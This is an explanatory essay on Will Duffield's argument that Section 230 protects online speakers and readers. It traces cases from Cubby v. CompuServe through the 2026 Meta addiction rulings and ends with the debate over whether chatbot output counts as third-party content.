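# Will Duffield on Section 230 and generative AI

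## Section 230 and Duffield's case that it protects users, 1996 to 2021

Section 230, a provision of United States law that Congress passed in 1996, limits when people can sue an online service over what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but usually cannot sue Facebook. The protection covers small forums and review sites as well as the largest companies. Politicians of both main American parties have attacked it.

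Will Duffield is an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. According to his profile page, the Cato Institute's *Will Duffield*, he studies the mix of government regulation and private rules that Americans' speech encounters online. In *Circumventing Section 230*, Duffield (2021) answered critics who see the law as a favour to technology companies by arguing that it mainly benefits people who speak and read online. By then, plaintiffs had begun trying to get around the law by suing over product design, most prominently in Herrick v. Grindr. Duffield has since described generative AI as a speech tool too.

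### The text

The core of Section 230, officially headed *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1). It bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." The word "publisher" matters because under libel law, a person who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as the person who first wrote it.

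The statute defines both phrases. An interactive computer service is any service or system that lets many people connect to a server, and the term includes companies that supply the software for doing so. This covers web forums, dating apps and library internet terminals. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided over the internet. A company can be both. For example, a newspaper's website is an interactive computer service when it hosts readers' comments and an information content provider when it publishes its own articles, so (c)(1) protects it only for the comments.

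Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for good-faith efforts to restrict material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if that material is constitutionally protected. It also covers those who give others the technical means to filter.

Section 230 is no defence to a federal criminal charge, and it does not change intellectual property law, so a copyright owner can still sue a site over a user's upload. It also does not affect communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims. State law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230.

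### Two New York cases and a bill

Before 1996, judges had to fit online services into categories from the print era. Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), which the course reader *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* excerpts at length, concerned a subscription service with thousands of information sources, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. A competitor, Cubby, sued CompuServe over remarks in Rumorville, including a description of Cubby's own product as a "start-up scam." The federal court likened CompuServe to an "electronic, for-profit library" because it had no chance to read the newsletter before subscribers did and no more editorial control than a newsstand. Such a distributor was liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the libel, and Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe did.

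This protection was only partial. A Cato Institute paper written thirty years after Section 230 passed describes it as essentially a notice-and-takedown regime, in which a complaint gave the service reason to know about the material, and the service could be liable if it did nothing. Services therefore had an incentive to know as little as possible about what they hosted.

Four years later Ain (1995), a New York state judge, reached the opposite conclusion in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy had two million subscribers and presented itself as a family-oriented network. It had content guidelines, software that scanned every post for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by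 hand. Ain still ruled that it was a publisher, because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control." He considered the objection that services would now give up moderating, and answered that the market would compensate a service for its greater control and the legal exposure that came with it.

Together, the two rulings gave services a reason not to moderate, because a service that checked its users' posts and missed something was liable for everything on its boards. A service that never looked was safe, at least until somebody complained. Duffield uses the common name for this, the "moderator's dilemma."

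Chris Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, read about the Prodigy ruling in the *Wall Street Journal* and began drafting a bill. He turned first to Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, as he later told a Senate subcommittee in *The PACT Act and Section 230* (Cox 2020). The House debated their amendment on 4 August 1995. In the Congressional Record (1995), Cox compares the two cases and calls the outcome "backward." Zoe Lofgren of California compared the rival Senate approach to holding a mailman liable for the contents of a plain brown envelope. The amendment passed by 420 votes to 4. The text before the House that day referred to information from "an" information content provider. The enacted law uses "another" instead, which makes explicit that a company gets no protection for its own content.

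Duffield describes the amendment as a compromise between advocates of internet speech and anti-obscenity campaigners led by Senator James Exon, whose Communications Decency Act targeted online pornography. But Cox insists that he and Wyden wrote their bill as a rebuke to Exon, and that House and Senate negotiators put both measures into the final act only because 84 senators had already voted for Exon's. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions in 1997, but Section 230 remained in force.

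The floor debate gives Duffield's user-centred reading limited support. He relies on the statute's opening findings, where Congress praised the internet as "a forum for a true diversity of political discourse." But in the debate, members talked mostly about keeping pornography away from children, and they wanted services to feel free to delete more. The concern for speech arose from the amount of material online. Bob Goodlatte of Virginia argued that no service could edit thousands of pages arriving every day from all kinds of sources, and that it was wrong to make one try.

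### Neutral tools

Duffield starts his argument by describing social media companies, marketplaces and ride-hailing apps as managers of "neutral tools," by which he means features that are open to nearly anyone with an account and have lawful uses, even if some people misuse them. Snapchat provides tools for editing and sharing images, but its users make the pictures. Uber matches riders with drivers, and bank robbers have tried to use it to order getaway cars.

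Duffield then turns to responsibility. The person holding a hammer decides whether to drive nails with it, use it as a paperweight, or break someone's skull. The law does not blame the manufacturer for the assault, or for failing to design a hammer that cannot hurt anyone. Duffield would treat a text box or a search function the same way.

Duffield concedes that digital toolmakers, unlike blacksmiths, have "some ostensible ability" to stop bad actors from continuing to use their products. He argues that this ability should not become a duty because of the scale involved. His figures, from around 2020, are 100 billion messages a day on Facebook's services and more than 400 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute. At 400 hours a minute, YouTube would receive 576,000 hours of video a day, which would take 72,000 people to watch at normal speed in eight-hour shifts without breaks.

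Software does not remove the difficulty, because it makes mistakes. If a platform scans a billion lawful, harmless messages a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it makes ten million mistakes a day. At a tenth of that error rate it would still make one million, and at Facebook's volume both numbers would be a hundred times larger. Making the filter more sensitive catches more bad posts but also more innocent ones. A filter that erred once in a million would wrongly flag only a thousand of the billion messages, so the strength of this argument depends on the error rate. Duffield's view that algorithms have trouble with local norms and context was a judgment about the software of 2021.

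Screening users before they join also has drawbacks. Facebook was surely easier to govern when it admitted only people with Harvard email addresses, but its members could not use it to talk to anyone else. Identity checks would shut out people without government documents and expose those who need anonymity. Duffield concludes that "opportunities to moderate content should not impose responsibilities to do so."

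He finds some precedent for this in the Prodigy ruling, even though Congress set out to overturn it. Ain had discussed Auvil v. CBS (1992), in which apple growers sued local television stations for carrying a *60 Minutes* report. The stations had the contractual right and the technical means to cut the programme, and a three-hour delay on the west coast in which to do it. The Auvil court still declined to hold them responsible, because liability would have required every station to have a full-time editorial board. Ain accepted that decision and distinguished Prodigy on the ground that it had chosen to edit, so even under his ruling the mere capacity to moderate did not create liability.

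Duffield's argument does not establish that platforms should have no legal duty to police content. He shows that perfect enforcement would ruin a platform, and that at some point well short of perfection the costs of more policing exceed the benefits. A critic can accept all his numbers and still ask for a duty of reasonable care. Duffield separately objects to that proposal because judges would differ over what is reasonable, and platforms would restrict lawful speech to satisfy the strictest of them.

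### The two limits

Duffield defends a service only if its tool has legitimate purposes and the provider takes no part in creating the content at issue.

His example of a failure on the first count is Silk Road, a defunct online market for illegal drugs. He grants that someone might have used it lawfully, but it was "so overwhelmingly oriented toward illegal commerce" that a federal judge refused it Section 230's protection in 2014. By this reasoning, an occasional lawful use does not protect a service whose business is mostly illegal. The example is weaker than it looks, because Silk Road's operator was facing a federal prosecution, and Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal charges. Section 230(c)(1) also does not require a lawful purpose.

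The statute's text firmly supports the second limit. In the endnotes, which the Cato Institute posts separately, Duffield explains that when a provider helps create content, the content no longer comes from "another," and the provider loses protection. Cox goes further, calling "in part" and "development of" the most important words in the statute. He says a site that develops a user's unlawful content, even in part, is liable along with the user. Courts usually decide how much help is too much by asking whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

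### Who receives the handout

Duffield most wants to answer the complaint that Section 230 is a handout to Big Tech. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, called it a "gift," and the Republican senator Josh Hawley called it "a sweetheart deal that no other industry enjoys." Duffield concedes that Google could probably not exist in its current form without the law. But he argues that if the law is a handout, it is one to "speakers and listeners," meaning everyone who posts on a platform or reads what others post.

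Duffield argues that shielding companies from liability also protects users, because liability would leave users with fewer tools. If the makers of movable type had been liable for how printers arranged the letters, he says, few presses would have existed, and writers and readers would have lost out. He adds that printing stayed rare in the Ottoman Empire for centuries. But he attributes this to the dominance of scribes and uncertain regulation, so the example shows how a scarcity of tools affects public debate better than it shows the effects of liability.

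Duffield also places Section 230 in a constitutional tradition. He follows the law professor Eugene Volokh in reading "the press" in the First Amendment as a technology open to anyone who wants to publish, rather than as the news industry. Authors rely on others to publish their work, so a government can silence them by frightening their printers. In Brandreth v. Lance (1839), a New York court lifted an order that had stopped a businessman from hiring a writer and a printer to produce a hostile biography of a rival. It lifted the order for all the defendants, including the printer. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court protected a paid political advertisement partly out of concern for people who "do not themselves have access to publishing facilities."

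This supports protecting intermediaries, but it does not show that the Constitution requires as much protection as Section 230 gives. Duffield allows that the First Amendment may guarantee no right to any specific technology. The Cubby court applied First Amendment principles directly and concluded that a distributor who knows of a libel can be liable. Section 230 has no such condition, so Duffield claims too much when he calls it a restatement of the First Amendment for the internet age.

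Duffield has a good counterexample to the charge that no other industry enjoys such protection. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun makers and sellers from many lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. Congress passed it after a wave of suits that treated making and selling modern firearms as negligent, and declared that such liability "threatens the diminution of a basic constitutional right and civil liberty." Both laws formally protect firms, but Duffield argues that their purpose is to keep individuals supplied with something they need to exercise a right. The example refutes the charge, but the comparison is unlikely to make readers who dislike the gun law think better of Section 230.

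Cox's recollections support Duffield's case. He testified that no company or lobbyist contacted him about the bill, and that he and Wyden barely heard from the leading services, including Prodigy and CompuServe. He also rejects as "entirely fictitious" the story that Congress meant to shelter an infant industry, though Duffield himself uses the phrase "infant industry" to describe the law's early years. The later Cato paper adds that getting a suit dismissed at the outset typically costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that goes on to discovery and trial can cost hundreds of thousands. Google can afford either, but a hobby forum can't, so it is odd to describe early dismissal as chiefly a benefit to large companies.

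The weak point in Duffield's case is the comparison to a hammer. Companies that make hammers, guns or printing type lose track of them after the sale and could do nothing about misuse even if a victim called. But a platform keeps running the tool while the misuse goes on, and the victim can tell it exactly which account is responsible. Duffield's argument from scale is strong against a duty to search billions of messages for trouble, but much less relevant to a duty to act on a specific report.

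In Zeran v. America Online (1997), the first major case on the statute, someone posted advertisements for T-shirts with slogans mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements, but he soon began receiving angry and threatening calls. He told the company, which removed posts but could not keep up with new ones, and the courts held that Section 230 barred his suit. A rule of liability after notice might have helped him. But it would also have given anyone who disliked a lawful post an easy way to get it removed, since a cautious company would delete the post before investigating the complaint, if it investigated at all. Duffield gives this point only half a sentence, where he warns that bad actors can game user flagging, but it answers the problem of the supervised hammer better than his error rates do.

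## Lawsuits over platform design, 2017 to 2026

Like Kenneth Zeran, Matthew Herrick could tell a company exactly which posts were hurting him. But by the time he sued the dating app Grindr in 2017, courts had been dismissing suits like Zeran's for twenty years, so his lawyers brought a design-defect claim, which treats an app as a product and blames the harm on how the company built it. They reasoned that if the fault lay in the product, the court would not have to treat Grindr as the publisher of someone else's words. Duffield spends much of his 2021 paper arguing that this reasoning fails.

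### Herrick v. Grindr

In 2015 Herrick met a man on Grindr whom Duffield calls J.C. After the relationship ended, J.C. set up a fake Grindr profile in Herrick's name and used it to invite strangers to Herrick's home for violent sex. More than a thousand men responded, and many harassed Herrick at home and at work. Herrick asked Grindr to remove the account. He also filed 14 police reports and obtained a protective order, which the police did not enforce. Months after he sued, federal prosecutors charged J.C. with cyberstalking.

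Herrick alleged under New York product liability law that Grindr was defective because it lacked "widely used, proven, and common safety software," and that the company had failed to warn people that stalkers could use the app as a weapon. For instance, Grindr could have blocked virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is connecting from and so help banned users return. Herrick's lawyers called such measures "safety processes" and distinguished them from publishing.

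The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the distinction in March 2019. It reasoned that J.C.'s profile and messages had hurt Herrick, and that the missing features mattered only because they might have made it harder for J.C. to post impersonating profiles or easier for Grindr to remove them. The court concluded that Herrick was suing Grindr for failing to block or delete third-party content, which is a publisher's job. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

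Duffield thinks the court was right, and adds that the proposed features would have endangered other people. Grindr users in countries that block the app need VPNs to reach it. If Grindr could link accounts to SIM cards or internet addresses, a hostile government could demand or steal those records. Iran and Saudi Arabia punish homosexuality with death. Duffield would let Grindr decide how to handle that trade-off.

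Grindr had told Herrick that it could not identify anyone on its site or stop people from reappearing. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, called this "nonsense," arguing that the inability to trace users was itself a design choice that suited Grindr's business model. Duffield accepts that it was a choice but defends it as reasonable. He puts more blame on the New York police, who did not enforce the protective order.

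The police failure does not determine what Grindr owed Herrick after he reported his impostor, and Grindr could have deleted that one profile without identifying every user. But a suit over a failure to delete is the clearest kind of publisher claim, which Section 230 bars. Herrick challenged Grindr's design to avoid that bar, and this led him to fault Grindr for lacking measures far more intrusive than the deletion he needed.

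### When a design claim is really a speech claim

In general terms, Duffield's test requires a court to determine how the alleged defect hurt the plaintiff. If the harm came only through something a user said, the plaintiff is suing over speech, however the complaint is worded. Section 230 then protects the company unless it helped make that speech unlawful.

The exception comes from Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people looking for roommates. To use the site, they had to disclose characteristics that housing-discrimination law protects, and their preferences about them, by choosing from answers the site had written. The court held that Roommates.com had helped develop this part of each profile, so the information did not come wholly from "another" provider.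 The site also offered a blank box where users could describe what they wanted, which the court treated as a neutral tool. The material contribution test follows this distinction, so a company that merely supplies the space where unlawful content appears keeps its protection.

Judge Alex Kozinski also warned that a clever lawyer can always argue that something on a website encouraged a user's wrongdoing. Unless courts resolve such close cases in favour of the site, he wrote, websites will "face death by ten thousand duck-bites." Duffield's forecast follows from this warning. He did not expect any one suit to destroy a platform, but he thought that suits over individual features "would dismantle the platforms piecemeal." Each successful suit would force platforms to add or remove a feature, and platforms would become more alike as the requirements accumulated.

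Herrick's lawyers had also argued that Grindr fell within the exception because its geolocation software processed users' data into something new, which made the result content "created" by Grindr. Duffield replies that a user's phone supplies the location, and that the user permits Grindr to show it to potential partners. If displaying it counts as creation, then so does resizing a photograph or grouping contacts into a friends list, and hardly any online service would keep its protection. This is a good answer for geolocation, but his examples all involve software that rearranges or displays what users supplied, so they do not show at what point processing becomes creation.

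### Armslist and "reasonable moderation"

In October 2012, Radcliffe Haughton shot seven people at a spa in Brookfield, Wisconsin, including his ex-wife, Zina Daniel Haughton, and then shot himself. A restraining order barred him from buying a gun, but he had found a private seller through Armslist, a classified-ad site for firearms. Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, sued the site in 2016. She objected that it let users search specifically for private sellers, whom most states do not require to run background checks, and that it had no registration requirement or waiting period.

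The Wisconsin Court of Appeals allowed the suit in 2018, reasoning that the design features were content that Armslist had created. The state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later. In its view, Daniel was really complaining that Armslist had hosted other people's advertisements and failed to monitor them, and Section 230 barred that claim "no matter how artfully pled." Private sales without a background check or a waiting period were legal in Wisconsin, so the search tool had a lawful use. Even if Armslist knew that some criminals used the tool, knowing this did not oblige it to stop them.

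Duffield considers Daniel's theory more threatening than Herrick's, because she wanted a website to obstruct sales that state law permitted. His test also fits her case less well, because a gun advertisement does harm only by leading to a sale, whereas J.C.'s lies were themselves the abuse.

Both defeats encouraged proposals to change the statute. Citron and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes wanted to protect only services that take "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses that "clearly create serious harm to others." Judges disagree about what is reasonable, and Duffield also objects that such a rule would reward moderation at the expense of privacy. He compares it to the "bad tendency" test, a long-abandoned First Amendment doctrine that let the government restrict speech with a natural tendency to produce crime. He also worries that nobody would dare to build some services, such as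 new forms of encrypted messaging. Citron and Wittes predicted that Omegle, which paired strangers for video chats, would probably lose its protection.

They can partly answer him. Citron proposed judging a platform's moderation practices as a whole, so a single missed post would not prove a company unreasonable. But a judge can rarely decide whether those practices are reasonable without evidence, so even a careful platform would face an expensive lawsuit.

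### A defect that needs no post

Some design-defect claims pass Duffield's test. In May 2021, the Ninth Circuit let one proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap*. The plaintiffs said that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed, together with a system of rewards, encouraged young people to film themselves driving too fast. As the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), the filter was dangerous whether or not anyone posted the footage. Snap could have made its product safer without altering anything its users said. Duffield's reasoning about *Herrick* is consistent with letting the claim proceed.

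Konstantino (2024), in *The Tort of Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, wants to extend this reasoning to social media generally. She argues that plaintiffs have begun to win because they now describe platforms as designed products. One of her examples is A.M. v. Omegle, a product liability suit that survived a Section 230 motion in 2022. Citron and Wittes had expected a new law to produce this result, but the plaintiff achieved it under the existing law, at least at that early stage.

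Konstantino also suggests that plaintiffs could find evidence in platforms' A/B tests, which show different designs to different groups of users and compare how the groups behave. The results can reveal what a company knew about a feature and may help prove causation. They could be especially useful against a Section 230 defence, because if two groups see much the same posts but only one has autoplay, a difference in how long they stay is hard to attribute to the posts.

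### The addiction suits

The Supreme Court could have settled some of this in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), which concerned YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. Duffield commented on the case for the Cato Institute before the Court considered it. The justices decided it without ruling on Section 230, leaving lower courts to work out the law, mostly in suits that accuse social media companies of addicting children.

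Massachusetts sued Meta over Instagram in October 2023. The state challenged endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, posts that vanish after a day, and about forty types of default notification. It also alleged that Meta built in a delay before showing a refreshed feed to heighten anticipation, as a slot machine does. On 10 April 2026 the state's highest court unanimously let the case go ahead. It was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars such claims, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts court rules* (2026).

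Meta argued that deciding how and for how long to show people posts is publishing, and that the features could not addict anyone without posts. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court looked to libel law, from which Congress took the word "publisher." It concluded that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it is based both on the company passing on information and on harm caused by what that information said. The state's claim was "indifferent as to the content published," so the court held that Section 230 did not apply. The state's accusation that Meta had lied about Instagram's safety survived more easily because those statements were Meta's own.

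The court considered its ruling consistent with the earlier cases. It cited Herrick as a suit that Section 230 properly barred, because the harm came from the ex-boyfriend's impersonating content, and Duffield explains the case the same way. He and the court disagree only if his test is broader than that. In places he writes of harm from specific pieces of user speech, a test that would not bar the Massachusetts claims. Elsewhere he extends the protection to any harm that stems from "some platform use of user-generated content," which includes endless scrolling. The narrower version fits the word "publisher" better. The broader one would protect a company whenever its product used other people's posts.

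Critics doubt that anyone can separate a feed from its content. Eric Goldman, a law professor, writes in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits, and perhaps eliminates, the statute in Massachusetts. That seems too strong, given how many earlier dismissals the court endorsed. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the state, welcomes the decision as a step towards accountability in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026).

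By then, a Los Angeles jury had reached a verdict in a similar case, K.G.M. v. Meta. The plaintiff, aged 20, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* (2026) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the jury decide whether features such as autoplay could cause harm independently of the particular videos. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has since asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that third-party content, not the platforms, had addicted the plaintiff.

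Duffield was right that plaintiffs would challenge platforms' features one at a time, but the damage to speech he predicted is harder to see so far. The Massachusetts ruling only allows a case to continue, and the K.G.M. award leaves Meta and Google to decide what, if anything, to redesign. The features at issue also matter less to people's ability to speak than the anonymity he defended in Grindr's case. But the R Street Institute is right to warn that if recommending and ranking speech counts as mere design, plaintiffs could use the same argument to avoid the First Amendment too.

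### Winning too late

Thousands more addiction suits are before a single federal judge in Oakland, California. She reviewed the challenged features and held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. Meta appealed part of her decision without waiting for a trial, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit."

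The difference between immunity from suit and a defence to liability decides when a defendant can appeal. Immunity from suit is a right not to face trial, which would be lost if the trial went ahead, so a defendant can appeal as soon as a judge refuses to recognise it. A defence to liability is a reason the defendant should win, and an appeals court can still apply it after the trial. Nguyen held that a right to avoid trial must normally be explicit, and she pointed to other statutes in which Congress had written "immune from suit." The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the features themselves.

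Meta relied on Section 230's clause on inconsistent state laws. The first half of the clause provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under such a law, and the second half rules out liability. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had read the first half as a bar on the suit itself, since otherwise it would add nothing to the second. It therefore heard Meta's appeal early, then ruled against the company on the substance. Nguyen thought Congress might have repeated itself for safety, or wanted to cover both court injunctions and orders by state agencies. She noted that negotiators had added the clause late, as one of several "minor modifications." In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon relay an objection from Jeff Kosseff, who has written a history of the statute. He says the negotiators added those words precisely to prevent litigation.

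Early dismissal matters even to a defendant who is sure to win, because winning later costs much more. Suppose a restaurant threatens to sue a small forum over a customer's honest review. If defending the case to the end would cost $200,000 and deleting the review would cost nothing, the forum has a strong incentive to delete it. Even a weak case can get the review removed if the restaurant credibly threatens to keep litigating. The digital-rights group EFF expects the Ninth Circuit's ruling to encourage such deletions, along with preventive filtering. This incentive is also some of the best support for Duffield's view that Section 230 protects users, since the customer loses the review without ever appearing in court.

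Trial judges can still dismiss a case early after the ruling. They can also permit an early appeal, although the Oakland judge refused permission for one group of claims. But defendants in the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit lose the right to an immediate correction when a trial judge wrongly lets a case continue. Immediate appeals also burden plaintiffs. Meta filed this one in 2024, and it took until August 2026 to fail. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that the court also refused to postpone the first trial, with jury selection due two days later. Mion (2026), in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits over child social media*, put the number of suits that could proceed at more than 3,000.

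Meta has asked the Supreme Court to take up the larger question. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported its request for review of the Massachusetts decision, and Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in a parallel Nevada case also concerns the scope of subsection (c)(1). Until the justices take it up, the recent rulings reinforce one another. When a plaintiff blames autoplay rather than a particular video, a judge can seldom reject the claim without evidence, and much of the expense begins with gathering that evidence.

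## Whose speech is a chatbot's answer? The debate from 2022 to 2026

In the suits against Meta, nobody disputed that users had made the posts and videos in the feed. But a chatbot's answer may consist of sentences no person wrote. Because Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, a court first has to decide whether the answer came from the user who prompted it, the people whose writing trained the model, or the company that runs it.

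### Printers, video recorders and open models

Duffield discussed generative AI in *How AI Could Shape the Future* (2023), a Human Progress Podcast interview that he and his Cato colleague Chelsea Follett seem to have recorded a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. He called ChatGPT and image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion "speech tools" and put them in the same constitutional category as the printing press. When the First Amendment was new, he said, only the pen and the press could record a speaker's ideas and carry them beyond the range of his voice. Courts have protected later expressive inventions in the same way, and he saw no reason to treat generative AI differently.

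Duffield said that responsibility for misuse "should rest with the user." Companies may sell printers without making sure that nobody prints government secrets or abusive images. The law allowed VHS recorders even though people could use them to copy tapes illegally. He applied the same rule to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that if someone retrains such a model to produce child sexual abuse imagery, the authorities should prosecute that person. He was objecting to a letter in which Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, had called open models unsafe. He thought only models that a company keeps on its own platform would meet her standard.

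Duffield worried that a capable assistant might help someone build a bomb they could never have built alone, and he thought it important to get the constraints on such systems right. But he expected many misuses to be worse if only vetted or powerful people had the technology.

Duffield's best example is the open-source model. A developer that has released a model's files cannot watch what people do with their copies, so it is like a hammer manufacturer. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it or cut off a user, which makes it more like Grindr.

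His other examples are less helpful, because a printer or a video recorder reproduces what someone feeds into it. If a printer added a false accusation to a letter about a neighbour, nobody would say its owner had misused it. Calling a chatbot part of "the press" does not identify the speaker either. A newspaper has First Amendment protection but can still be liable for its own libels.

### What his 2021 principles imply

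Duffield does not appear to have said publicly how Section 230's wording applies to model output, so any answer drawn from his 2021 paper is an inference.

Much of the paper supports treating the output as third-party content. Almost anyone with an account can use a chatbot, most people use it lawfully, and the user decides what to ask for. In the interview, Duffield described a young man with a cognitive difficulty who ran a lawn-mowing business and struggled to write to his customers. He typed a rough description of each email into ChatGPT and got back polished business English. The customers would surely regard the emails as his.

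Duffield's defence of Grindr's geolocation is also relevant to chatbots, since he argued there that software does not create information merely by processing it. He applied Section 230 even to information that a tool processes but never widely publishes, such as an Uber driver's current location. That would matter for chatbots because often only one person sees an answer.

But he also excluded providers that take part in creating the content. In the interview, he said that generative systems produce a "wholly novel" picture or text rather than stitching together pieces of existing work. That description is hard to reconcile with calling what they do mere processing. An Uber driver's phone supplies a location that was already a fact about the driver, whereas a model can generate an accusation that appears in neither the prompt nor its training data.

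Duffield's rule for misuse assigns responsibility only to the user, but the statute's words "in whole or in part" allow for two responsible parties, which sharpens the conflict. Proving that the user wrote the prompt shows that another provider was involved, but not that the company had no part in the result.

Suppose the man who mows lawns tells ChatGPT to write an email saying that a rival steals from his customers. Under the material contribution test, the company can reasonably argue that everything unlawful in the email came from him, because he supplied the accusation and the model only worded it. Now suppose that a customer asks whether the rival has a criminal record, and the model invents a conviction for theft. Duffield's principles support protecting the company in the first case. In the second, the customer asked an honest question, so Duffield's rule about misuse doesn't apply,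 and his limit on taking part in creating content points towards liability.

### Responsible "in part"

Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, expected courts to reach much the same conclusion from the statute's text. He argued that when a model drafts an essay at a user's request, a court would find it hard to deny that the model develops the content at least in part. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets. Perault thought some products built on a model could keep their protection, such as a search engine that used one only to rank results or highlight passages from them, because the underlying text would still be someone else's.

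He also considered what Congress would have to change to protect chatbots. One option was to delete "in part" from the definition, so that a company would count as a content provider only if it was responsible for all of the content. This would protect a company whose model answered a user's prompt, but it would also protect many other companies that had helped create unlawful material. Perault saw this as an obvious drawback.

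Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, agrees with Perault about the existing law. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes him telling the *Washington Post* in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense." A sponsor's opinion nearly thirty years later does not bind a court, and nobody in the 1995 debate had a chatbot in mind. But Cox's view follows from the words "in part," which he had already stressed to the Senate in 2020.

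Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the subject during the argument in Gonzalez v. Google in February 2023. He said that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." He was echoing a part of Section 230 that also protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." A company could use that language to defend a model that summarises an article, since a summary is a kind of digest. Gorsuch thought generated material was not protected, but he asked the lawyers to "assume that's right" and moved on to recommendations.

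Some critics want to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 that the output of Claude or ChatGPT is not the information of "another," and he urged Congress to say so before lower courts decided otherwise. He reasoned that the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which it runs. His testimony, which also appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230*, allows an exception for hosting. If a user makes a defamatory image with an AI tool and posts it on Facebook, Section 230 may still protect Facebook, whether or not it protects the company that made the tool.

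Carson's argument works for a chatbot that composes its own answers, but it shows less about a product that uses a model for some other purpose. For example, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises that using generative AI to moderate posts may be protected, while using it to enhance or revise them may not be. A company also controls the training and settings of its moderation model, but the posts it moderates are still the users' own.

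### The comparison with a search engine

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the fullest early case for protecting chatbots. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), she argued that courts had already decided similar cases about search engines. Google automatically generates snippets, the short extracts under each search result, and a federal appeals court held in O'Kroley v. Fastcase that Section 230 covers them. Another court protected search suggestions because a suggested phrase showed only that other websites and users had already linked it to the plaintiff's name.

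Miers thought ChatGPT worked in much the same way. It produced nothing until a user prompted it, and it drew its answers from text that other people had put online. She compared it to the blank box on Roommates.com. OpenAI did not encourage unlawful requests and had trained ChatGPT to refuse many of them. She conceded that Section 230 would probably not protect OpenAI if it had hard-coded an unlawful answer.

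The blank box on Roommates.com is a weak comparison for a chatbot. The site displayed whatever a user typed in the box. A chatbot exchange contains both a prompt and an answer, and only the prompt resembles that text.

Eugene Volokh, whose account of "the press" Duffield had adopted, considered the argument from training data in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He accepted that a model's output derives partly from other people's writing, but pointed out that everyone's writing does. Courts have protected people who copy someone else's online text into their own posts. But if Volokh took each word from a different web page and arranged them into a new libel, he would still be responsible for it. He thought the same should apply to an AI company, whose program assembles an accusation "word by word" from material that never contained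 it.

Volokh also distinguished chatbots from search engines because readers attribute their output differently. When a search leads to a defamatory blog post, readers recognise the post as the blogger's. An AI program presents its answer as its own, so readers judge the answer by the program's reputation, which can make a false statement more damaging. He allowed a possible exception for programs that accurately restate or summarise existing material, even in different words.

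His example refutes the claim that output belongs to the people who wrote the training data, at least when the model has invented something. It is less effective against the claim that the output belongs to the user. In a comment under her article, Miers said that remixing was not her strongest argument, and that the better one was that content creation "rests with the user that provides the query." She was unsure what would follow if an AI acted without any human prompting. Another commenter wondered who the creator would be if a model's output became its next prompt.

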